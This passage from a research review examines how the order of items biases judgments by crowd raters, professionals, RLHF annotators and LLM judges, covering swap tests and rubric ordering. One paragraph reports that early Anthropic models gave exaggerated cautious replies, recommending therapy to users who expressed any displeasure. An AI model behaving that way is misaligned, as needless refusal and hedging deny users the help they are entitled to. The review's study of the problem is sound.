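The coefficient of 0.03 is small, but it probably understates the effect. The translations had no expert scores, so the researchers used the average score from at least 15 workers as the correct answer, and all of those workers had seen the translations in the same order. If a good translation raises everyone's score for the next one, it raises the average too, and the regression treats the increase as real quality. In a simpler comparison, translations that followed a high-quality one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-quality one, and averaging 15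 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. But this comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the translations themselves, so neither it nor the regression isolates the order effect.

Averaging workers' scores usually removes individual errors but not errors that all the workers share. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend showing each worker the translations in a different random order. They expect a shared order to do little harm when the goal is to rank whole translation systems, since each system's output appears at random places. But the scores of individual translations stay biased, which matters when developers train an automatic metric on them.

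A reward model also learns from individual judgments. If raters judge answers in random order, carryover should mostly add noise to its training data. Carryover becomes a systematic bias when certain kinds of answers tend to follow others, as they do within a conversation or when each week's answers come from a newer model.

### Crowd judges at Bing

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) studied labels that Microsoft routinely collected while developing its search engine, Bing. Judges rated web pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", and the researchers converted these ratings to a 0–100 scale. The judges had passed a qualifying test, faced regular audits and earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

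The researchers looked for anchoring in more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges by comparing the first label in each session with the later ones. After a first label of "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". After a first label of "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect".

Some of this could come from differences between judges, because a harsh judge will start with a low label and keep giving low labels. The timing of the matches is better evidence of an order effect. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the chance of a match then declined until it levelled off some time after the tenth label, whereas a judge's lasting habits would produce matches at the same rate throughout the session.

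As judges worked, their scores rose by about 1.1 points per hour and varied less, and each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Thomas and colleagues suggest that tired judges find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. Separately, scores rose by about half a point with each additional page a judge saw from the same website.

The time of day mattered more than any of these. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the early hours to 2.7 above it around midday. Two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges rate the old version at 4 a.m. and the new one at lunchtime, the new one may look better only because of the timing. In April 2021 one of Bing's metrics, which usually varied by about 0.1 a day, fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. It recovered when Microsoft collected more labels. The drop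 had coincided with a religious festival in the countries where many of the judges lived, but nobody could confirm that the festival caused it.

Thomas and colleagues also measured position bias. They showed 1,000 inexperienced judges two pages of search results that were identical except for a neon green background that made one hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, and 21% did when it was on the right. Half of the judges saw each arrangement, so this was a small experiment. Experienced judges comparing about 5,000 ordinary pairs favoured the left by only about 2%. Their experience may explain the difference, but they also compared different pages.

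### Asylum, loan and umpire decisions

Order can affect people's decisions even when the consequences are serious, though it might affect them less. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) used a regression much like Mathur and colleagues' to study professionals in three fields. In all three, people were less likely to make a decision if they had just made the same one.

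American immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and judges normally hear them in the order in which they arrive. Across about 150,000 decisions by 357 judges, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The difference rose to 3.3 points for successive cases of the same type on the same day, excluding judges who almost always decided the same way. In this smaller sample, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials. That is a large difference given the average grant rate of 29%, and an applicant's place in the queue was a matter of luck.

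The loan data came from a field experiment in India, in which bank officers reviewed six old applications in random order. When officers earned the same amount for approving a good or a bad loan, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points, but it fell to about 5 when pay depended on accuracy. Most sets contained four good loans and two bad ones, so a bad loan was slightly more likely after a good one, and even accurate officers would have alternated a little. This is unlikely to explain the effect, because the results stayed similar when the researchers controlled for the true quality of each loan.

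Baseball provides the best measure of whether a decision was correct. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike or a ball according to where it crossed the plate, and a tracking system records that location. Across 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, even for pitches in the same place. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called strike, so changes in the pitches can't explain the result. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones.

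Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. In the asylum and loan data, whether the previous decision was a yes or a no predicted the next one, and the strength of the previous case added nothing to the prediction. If people were contrasting one case with another, a very strong case should have made the next one look worse. But the researchers could only estimate how strong each case was, so they don't rule out contrast.

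In these studies, people making two-way decisions tended to move away from their last answer, while people using rating scales tended to stay close to earlier ones. The answer format may be the reason, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and there are exceptions. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports an interview with an annotator who had rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). The annotator suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it describes a shift away from earlier ratings on a continuous scale.

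None of these people were comparing chatbot answers, so the size of the effects may not carry over to AI feedback. But the umpire result suggests that order should matter most when two answers are nearly equal.

### One round of feedback training

In all these projects, the items existed before anyone judged them. When developers train a model over several rounds, the early judgments help determine what people judge later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how this worked at Anthropic:

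1. Crowd workers chat with the current models. At each turn they see two answers and choose one, and the conversation continues from that answer.
2. Researchers mix the new comparisons with the existing ones and train a new reward model on them.
3. They use reinforcement learning to train a new language model that scores highly under this reward model.
4. They give the new model to the crowd workers, and the process starts again.

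Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, it trained a new model instead of continuing to train the previous one, so earlier rounds could affect the new model only through the data they had produced.

That influence starts within a single conversation, since each choice determines what the worker replies to next. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful answer, so these conversations became more harmful as they went on. The data therefore contained little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request later in a conversation. Many of the project's earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness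 and too little for helpfulness, and they think their method of collecting data contributed.

A similar loop can form between rounds. If a model uses bullet points in half of its answers and writes two answers independently, half of the pairs will contain one answer with bullets and one without. Suppose a slight bias in the first batch of ratings leads to a model that uses bullets 90% of the time. Only 18% of the new pairs will contain one of each, so raters have fewer chances to correct the bias. At 99%, only about 2% will. Bai and colleagues were concerned that reinforcement learning would reduce the variety of answers in this way. They partly addressed the problem by giving workers several models at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

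The comparisons also became harder. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of workers' choices on data from the original model. Its accuracy fell to 70% on data from the next phase, in which a reward model had picked the best of several answers, and to 67% on data from the weekly rounds.

To test whether the weekly rounds had helped, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first phase and another on an equally large mixture from all three phases. Crowd workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Because the amount of data and the training settings were the same, the experiment shows that the later data were more useful. It doesn't show whether the order of the rounds mattered, because both the models that wrote the answers and the workforce had changed. The researchers caution that the quality of their workers probably improved during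 the project.

In one set of comparisons, the gaps between models were smaller than in a previous study. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in how the models sampled text, but they suggest that workers' expectations may also have changed, since the workers had mostly been talking to better models. This would be an order effect on the workers themselves, specifically a contrast effect spanning weeks of work, but it can't be confirmed from the published results.

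### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

Meta used a similar process for its Llama 2 chat models. It collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. According to *Llama 2* (2023), fresh comparisons were necessary because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when a new version of the chat model writes different kinds of answers.

In later batches, as the models improved, raters more often said that one answer was only negligibly better or that they were unsure, and the prompts also seem to have become harder. On these near-ties, Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the raters only 55% of the time, compared with 81% when they rated one answer significantly better. If order affects raters most on close calls, as it does umpires, later batches would be more vulnerable to order effects even if the raters themselves hadn't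 changed, though Meta did not test this.

Meta trained the early versions with rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and developers train on the one the reward model scores highest. For V3, Meta used only answers from V2. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, which is the best-known example of forgetting in this project. From then on, Meta also included the best answers from all previous versions, such as V1 and V2, and reported that this solved the problem.

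The explanation is plausible because the report indicates that each new version started again from the base model. V3 could therefore learn V2's skills only from V2's answers that the reward model selected. A skill that was rare among those answers could easily disappear, and bringing back older answers would restore it.

The evidence is thin, however. Meta's researchers noticed the decline by reading the model's output and published no figures for the loss or the recovery. Later versions also had more comparisons and better reward models, and Meta added a second reinforcement learning algorithm after V4. Any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery.

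*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. An early judgment could therefore keep influencing the reward model long after it was no longer used for DPO.

### Returning to earlier models

More recently, developers have often trained a model in specialised stages, such as reasoning and then general conversation, and they expect it to forget some of what it learned earlier. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes every round of updates, including updates to models already in use, as a risk to what earlier rounds established.

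One remedy is to use earlier versions of the model as teachers. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 found that optimising for different goals in sequence could gradually weaken earlier skills, as they explain in *GLM-5* (2026). They therefore added a final stage to recover them. The current model writes answers to prompts from the earlier stages, and the model saved at the end of the relevant stage evaluates each token, or piece of a word. The training signal for a token is

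log(p_teacher / p_current)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the current model gives it 10%, the signal is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are the other way round, the signal is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely.

NVIDIA added a similar repair stage within the training sequence of its model Nemotron-Cascade 2, but the teacher for each category of benchmark was whichever saved model had scored best at any point in the sequence. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a carefully designed order of stages causes much less forgetting than an arbitrary one. Even so, scores kept fluctuating during training, and different stages harmed different skills.

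These repairs are good evidence that later stages can damage earlier skills, since developers would be unlikely to spend computing power on a problem they didn't have. They also make the effect of order harder to see in the finished model. A bad sequence followed by a good repair could produce a model close to the one a good sequence would produce, and a report on one finished model can't show how close.

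The controlled experiments in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) give some idea of how much such repairs can achieve. After five stages of learning from a series of specialist teachers, models that also trained towards their own previous version scored 3.8 points higher on average than models that did not, and 9.4 points higher on safety. They did no better on the newest skill, which no later stage could have eroded. Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change of format. On one reasoning benchmark, the scoring program read only lines that contained the word "answer" and named an option, so a model could lose points by phrasing its conclusion differently. A fall in a benchmark score between two rounds may therefore not mean that the model has lost a skill.

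*ACLArena* (2026), which studies how models learn over many stages, assumes that safety training comes last, just before release. This order keeps the other stages from weakening the safety training, but the safety stage can still alter skills learned earlier.

Once a model is in public use, its users' behaviour can influence later versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated improvement of a social chat product with millions of users. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, but the developers also used signals from users' behaviour. If people who disliked one version stopped using the product, the next version would have learned more from those who stayed. Engagement rose after the launch in July 2024, but that could reflect a better model or a change in who was using it.

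### Separating order from everything else

Suppose the average rating of a model's answers rises from 6.0 in the first week to 6.5 in the fifth. The model may have improved, but raters may also have become more lenient, new raters may have joined, or people may have started asking easier questions. These changes affect each other, because a better model changes what people ask and what they expect.

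Thomas and colleagues recommend including some of the same items in different batches, which would help here. If raters in the fifth week give the first week's answers only 5.5, their standards have risen, and the model has improved by about a full point. The repeated items wouldn't show why standards rose. Raters may have been comparing the old answers with better ones they had seen since, or the project may have hired stricter people.

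Labelling projects that shuffle their items avoid part of this problem, because the quality of one item then has little to do with the quality of the next. But the rater's mood can still affect neighbouring scores. Someone in a generous mood for ten minutes will give several high scores in a row, which looks like anchoring in a regression. Mood is harder to use as an explanation for the tendency to alternate, since a lasting mood should make neighbouring decisions more alike.

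Records of multi-round training are weaker evidence still, because the items, raters, data and model all change together and there is usually only one history to examine. Meta had one V3, which had learned only from V2. To test whether the order of the rounds caused the loss of rhyming, Meta would have had to train a second V3 on the same answers and comparisons in a different order. The equivalent test is much easier with human raters, because a researcher can randomize which answers each person sees first.

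## Experiments that randomise the order human raters see

Randomly assigning sequences to raters lets researchers separate the effect of order from the effects of everything that changes along with it, which they can't do from labelling records. With enough raters, a difference in ratings between two sequences that is too large to be chance must come from the sequences.

Randomising the order gives stronger evidence of order effects when the items are shuffled separately for each rater. The same item then appears early for some raters and late for others, so the researcher can compare its scores directly. If everyone sees the same shuffled order, each item has only one position and this comparison isn't possible.

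### Judging circles

To test their model of a rater who doesn't know the range, Wang and Pananjady used a task too simple for anyone to disagree about quality. They showed 240 online workers five circles, one at a time, and asked which tenth of the set each circle belonged to by size. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy and couldn't change earlier answers. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers.

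The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Early scores bunched together and later scores spread out, as the model predicts. But the simplest version of the model also predicts the same score for every opening circle, and workers gave larger opening circles higher scores, perhaps because they had seen example shapes in the instructions and could reasonably assume that a circle would fit on their screen.

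In a second experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles and then five large ones, while another 25 saw the same five large circles twice. On a scale of 1 to 10, the last five circles averaged 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. Most of this difference comes from the task rather than a contrast effect, because workers had to place each circle within their own set of ten, which made the correct averages 8 and 5.5. The better evidence of an order effect comes from the second group, where the same five circles averaged 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second time.

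A third experiment looked for pairs that workers would score in the wrong order. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first, then the three largest, and finally the second-smallest. Only ten scored the first and last circles in the right order. Another 50 workers saw those two circles swapped, and 49 scored them in the right order. The three large circles made the last one seem small, which fit the right order when it was the smallest.

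Wang and Pananjady's correction, which rebuilds the ranking by inserting each item in turn, performed worse on these data than the theory might suggest. A newer version lets the analyst assume that the rater had seen n₀ imaginary items before starting. The expected score of the t-th item is then r/(n₀ + t + 1), where r is its rank among all the items so far, including the imaginary ones. As n₀ grows, the correction shrinks until it leaves the ranking by raw scores unchanged.

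On the data from the 240 workers, raw scores already ranked the circles well and the correction overshot, especially with a small n₀. The correction beat raw scores in the other two experiments, although the one with ten circles needed an n₀ of 5 or 10. Wang and Pananjady tried several values on the same data, whereas a labelling project would have to choose a good one in advance. The correction helped in the experiments with deliberately lopsided sequences and hurt in the one that covered every order equally, so a project that already shuffles the queue separately for each rater probably has little to gain from it. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an aid to discussion, not as a replacement for the scores.

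### Fifty tweets in a row

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people in the United States who each checked 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The later a tweet appeared, the less often people marked it as either. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Tiredness or boredom could explain this, but the study's design can't confirm it.

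The evidence for this decline is weaker than it first appears. The researchers shuffled each batch once, and all 15 people who labelled it saw the same order, so no tweet appeared both early and late. If the nastier tweets happened to land near the front, the labels would show the same slope. The published margins of error are about what you would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but there were only 3,000 tweets, and people tend to agree about a given tweet. If labels of the same tweet correlate at 0.4, the real margins would be about two and a half times as wide. Chance could then easily account for the hate-speech slope, and the offensive-language slope would have borderline statistical significance.

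A different comparison in the same data avoids this problem. Some people marked hate speech in all 50 tweets and then went through them again marking offensive language, while others made the two passes in the opposite order. Both groups saw the same tweets. At the start of a batch, the estimated share marked offensive was about 60% when that pass came first and 55% when it came second. The share marked as hate speech barely differed, at 34% and 35%. People may have been less willing to call a tweet offensive after deciding that it wasn't hateful, or they may have been less attentive on the second pass.

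### Choosing what raters see first

If the first few items set a rater's scale, a project could choose those items deliberately. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, tried this with 1,640 people who scored the sentiment of customer reviews from 1 to 5. Starting with very positive reviews lowered scores overall, and starting with very negative ones raised them. The researchers call this anchoring, but it is a contrast effect in the terms used here because scores move away from the opening reviews.

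The researchers then used a statistical model of earlier sequences to find rules for a better opening: the first review should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, and the third should be near the middle of the scale. The second and third should also be reviews that people tend to agree on. Raters scored three such reviews before the real batch of 15, and the researchers threw those three scores away.

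| Opening | Average error on the 15 food reviews |
|---|---|
| No extra reviews | 0.58 |
| Three random reviews | 0.54 |
| Three chosen reviews | 0.47 |

The errors are in points on the five-point scale and exclude the rounding error that even a perfect rater would make with whole numbers. About a third of the improvement came from having any warm-up, and the rest from choosing the reviews. The chosen opening helped most at the start, cutting the error on the first five reviews from 0.61 to 0.46. The same rules reduced the error on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

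For some experiments, Toker and colleagues kept recruiting people until differences became statistically significant, which makes positive results easier to get. They also defined the correct score as the average of many other raters' scores, so a lower error means closer agreement with those raters. Starting every rater on the same items gives them all the same reference point, so averaging their scores won't remove any bias it causes.

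### Seeing the AI's view first

People now often see an AI's opinion of an item before they judge it themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw none. People readily adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose. The suggestions didn't save time. Because the comparison group never saw a suggestion, the experiment measures the effect of seeing one but doesn't test whether its timing matters.

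The closest test of timing is *First Impressions* (2026), which studied how people form opinions from customer reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary had the most influence when people read it before the reviews. When they read it afterwards, they often didn't revise their opinion at all. Negative summaries also had more influence than positive ones. A preregistered study in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found a similar order effect using an arbitrary number instead of an AI's opinion. People estimated a quantity after seeing the number either before or after some background information. On average, the gap between their estimate and the number was 51% of the gap between the number and the truth when the number came first, and 68% when it came later. The number therefore had more influence when it came first, the opposite of what a recency effect would predict.

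People who form a view before seeing an AI's can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts recorded their own estimate, saw an AI's, and could then revise. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, so an expert who began at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end near 50%. The AI's influence seemed to be stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes. But the revised estimate is no longer independent of the AI, so anyone who wants an independent human check has to keep the first one.

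An AI's earlier record might also affect how much people trust its next suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten AI-suggested emissions figures each against company reports. They randomly made the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong, expecting this to affect how people handled the other seven. However, the two main patterns they report concern other factors. People accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant supplying the right figure, and people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

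These experiments involve labels, summaries and numbers. None of them shows raters an AI's critique of a chatbot answer before or after they judge it, which is the case that matters most for AI feedback.

### A choice the rater never made

Raters often explain a choice after making it, so the explanation depends on the choice. In the choice-blindness study in *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some comparisons, a new page showed only the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

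Workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. The written reasons show that workers missed swaps in different ways. In 42 cases, the worker defended something specific in the answer they had rejected. In 69, the reasons matched the answer they had chosen, as if they were writing from memory without looking closely at the page. The other 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards.

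The study shows that a written justification is a poor check on a recorded choice. If a mis-click or software fault reverses a label, the worker may well justify the wrong answer, and the justification will then match the wrong label in the training data. The 91% rate of unnoticed swaps doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the experimenter introduced the errors after the workers had chosen. Many of the choices may also have been nearly arbitrary, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

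The study provides little evidence about order effects. Nobody saw the same steps in a different sequence, and the workers never chose again between the swapped answers, so it can't show whether a false record changes later preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces in which people were falsely led to believe they had chosen a face, and the manipulated preference carried over into their later choices. That would be path dependence, and it could affect raters who see their own past labels while working.

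### Preferences made on the spot

These results fit an older idea in psychology, that people often construct a preference when asked for one instead of recalling one they already hold. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to AI feedback, arguing that people judging an unfamiliar or value-laden answer use whichever considerations come to mind, and that wording, context and order affect which ones do. One annotator scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where a person has no view and answers only because the task requires it.

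The way someone asks a question can change the answer even when the goals of the person answering stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle that gained or lost points on a grid, with the same scoring rules throughout. The vehicle might collect more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other. Training people to judge in a particular way changed which clip they preferred, and in some settings so did rewording the question alone.

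A defender of current methods can appeal to random-utility models. In these models, a person's liking for an answer has a fixed part and a part that varies between occasions, and the person picks whichever answer they like more at the time. Bradley–Terry is a model of this kind. If someone picks answer A over B on 75% of occasions, Bradley–Terry represents this as a mild preference, with a reward gap of about 1.1, and the defender would consider it reasonable to train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model can't distinguish a mild preference from no preference, or random variation from variation that depends on something irrelevant, such as presentation order.

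A project can treat order effects as noise only if it counterbalances, showing each response first equally often. Suppose raters prefer response A 90% of the time when they read it first and 60% when they read it second. With both orders equally common, A wins 75% of comparisons and the reward gap is 1.1. If the software always shows A first, A wins 90% and the gap doubles to 2.2, even though the raters are the same.

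*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the noise to expect in human ratings. Ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance.

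In the random-utility model, if a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two independent judgments agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to the observed 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so about one choice in five would go against the person's usual preference. This estimate assumes that every pair is equally difficult and ignores ties. The baseline for a test that reverses the order of the answers is the 32% of choices that changed here on a simple repeat.

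Noise of this kind does less damage when it is spread evenly across pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* also tested a small reward model after deliberately reversing 30% of its training labels. Reversing random pairs changed the model's preference on about 20% of test pairs, while reversing the closest pairs changed it on 40%. Order effects may well be concentrated on close pairs, as they were for baseball umpires. But the experiment exaggerates the danger, because it reversed all the closest pairs and an order effect would reverse only some of them.

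### Long chatbot answers

Very little of this evidence comes from people comparing the long answers chatbots now write. The randomised sequences used circles, tweets and customer reviews. The choice-blindness study used chatbot answers, but none was longer than 500 characters, about a short paragraph. The 68% figure comes from recent models' answers to people's real questions, but that test measured repetition, not order. Longer answers could make order matter more, because readers have to remember the first answer while reading the second, or less, because they give readers more to judge by.

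*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) is a large study in which workers rated language models' answers to workplace tasks. The researchers first displayed the answers in a fixed order and later switched to a random one. In both periods, answers to longer tasks were less likely to score at least 7, the study's threshold for an acceptable answer. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log odds of reaching that score fell by 0.36 with the fixed order and 0.24 with the random order. The fixed order may have made the models look worse on long tasks than they were, but anything else that changed between the two periods could also have contributed to the difference.

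## Tests that reverse the answers or arguments shown to a judge

People remember answers they have already compared, so it is hard to test the same person on a pair in both orders. An AI judge keeps no memory between calls, so a researcher can show it a pair in one order and then in the other, thousands of times. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the cost of 19,500 such judgments at under $7 with an inexpensive commercial model.

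### What a swap test measures

In a swap test, a judge compares answers X and Y twice, once with X first and once with Y first. The brackets in the table show which answer the judge chose in each verdict.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First (X) | Second (X) | Consistent preference for X |
| Second (Y) | First (Y) | Consistent preference for Y |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
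| First (X) | First (Y) | Inconsistent, favours the first position |
| Second (Y) | Second (X) | Inconsistent, favours the second position |
| First (X) | Tie | Inconsistent, leans towards the first position |

The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs with an inconsistent result. The direction of the bias is whether more of those pairs favour the first position or the second. Since chance should favour both positions about equally, a lopsided split points to a position bias.

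Random variation can make a judge contradict itself even if order has no effect. A judge that chose between X and Y by coin toss would do so on half of the pairs, and one that chose at random among X, Y and a tie would do so on two-thirds. Two-thirds is the highest rate to expect from any judge whose chances of choosing X, Y or a tie stay the same in both orders, so a rate well above that must come partly from the order.

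Researchers have known about this problem since they began studying AI judges systematically. Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced the MT-Bench set of test conversations, reported that judges could favour an answer because of its position, and proposed judging each pair in both orders. They also found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, which encouraged developers to use AI judges despite the bias.

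### Inconsistency rates by judge

Feng and colleagues first sampled 1,120 pairs and found inconsistency rates of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Llama rate is above two-thirds, so noise alone can't explain it.

They then tested 13 models on 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were closer in quality. The hard version is more like training, where a judge often compares several answers from the same model.

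| Judge | Inconsistency, easy pairs | Inconsistency, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. Every model was less consistent on the hard pairs, and most were inconsistent about three times as often. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their detailed results support that figure only for Gemini. The students' rates aren't directly comparable with the models' because a different student judged each order, so the students' rates include ordinary disagreement between people.

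The models' rates of inconsistency combine position bias with noise, and the study doesn't report how often a verdict changed when the order stayed the same, which would help separate the two. However, Feng and colleagues ran the test ten times on two models, which allows a rough check. For Qwen3 4B, the overall rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points between runs. If every pair had the same chance of being inconsistent in each run, the standard deviation across 9,750 pairs would be about 0.34 points at the model's easy rate and 0.49 at its hard rate. The observed deviation is smaller, which suggests that mostly the same pairs were inconsistent every time. If verdicts varied at random, those pairs would be consistent in some runs, so this pattern points to a real effect of order. The evidence is weaker for the other model, Qwen3 30B, whose rate had a standard deviation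 of about 0.26 points.

Some of the inconsistency seems to arise because judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, its inconsistency rate fell by about a sixth. Combining the verdicts of three strong models helped much less, cutting the rate on hard pairs by 2% compared with the best of the three.

More consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the inconsistency rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions whose better answer was already known. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would have an inconsistency rate of zero.

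### The direction and size of the bias

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of the bias in three models that compared summaries of news articles. The models could call a tie, and the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero to minimise random variation. The table covers only pairs whose verdict changed with the order.

| Judge | Changed verdicts | First both times | Second both times | Other |
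|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

A split of 794 to 1 can't be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed its verdict more than six times as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash. These results come from one kind of task, so a model that favours the second summary might not favour the second of two essays or proofs.

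To estimate how strong the bias is, Zhang and colleagues add a term for position to a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. In a simplified notation, the log-odds that the judge chooses X over Y are

d + b when X comes first, and d − b when X comes second.

Here d is the judge's preference for X over Y, and b is the bias toward the first position, which is negative if the judge favours the second. A single order gives only the sum d + b, so a strong preference and a strong bias look the same. With both orders, the average of the two log-odds of choosing X gives d, and half the difference between them gives b. Suppose a judge chooses X 95% of the time when X comes first and 27% of the time when X comes second. The log-odds are about 3 and −1, so the judge prefers X (d is about 1), but the bias toward the first position is twice as strong (b is about 2).

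If a judge considered two summaries equally good and did not call a tie, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the first one about 1% of the time, GPT-4o mini about 24% and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 45%. The DeepSeek estimate is compatible with no bias.

### The order of a scoring rubric

Position can still matter when a judge scores one answer at a time. The prompt often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores with a description of each, and the judge picks one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, reordered this list for six open-weight models. For a five-point scale, they used ten orders in which each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time.

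When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option in the list 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS 120B picked each close to 20% of the time. If the list runs from 1 to 5, favouring the last option raises scores and favouring the first lowers them.

The ranking of answers also changed, which a pull that raised every score equally would not cause. Xu and colleagues compared the average of ten readings in the usual order with the average over the ten arrangements, and found that the best of four answers was different for 15–41% of prompts. Position bias probably doesn't account for all of this, since even GPT-OSS 120B, the least biased judge, had a different winner for 21–38% of prompts. At a temperature of zero, repeated readings in the same order nearly always give the same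 whole number, so several answers may tie for the top, and averaging over arrangements can break the tie.

Order also matters when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and relevance. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The judge scores later criteria after writing the earlier scores, so those scores, rather than position itself, may have caused the change.

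Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over ten arrangements of the options increased agreement with human scores. Three arrangements achieved 70% of that gain, while ten readings in the usual order achieved only 8%. Random arrangements worked about as well as balanced ones. The gain was clearest for judges with a strong bias, because removing a weak bias leaves the other reasons a model and a person might disagree.

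### Is position a way of expressing indifference?

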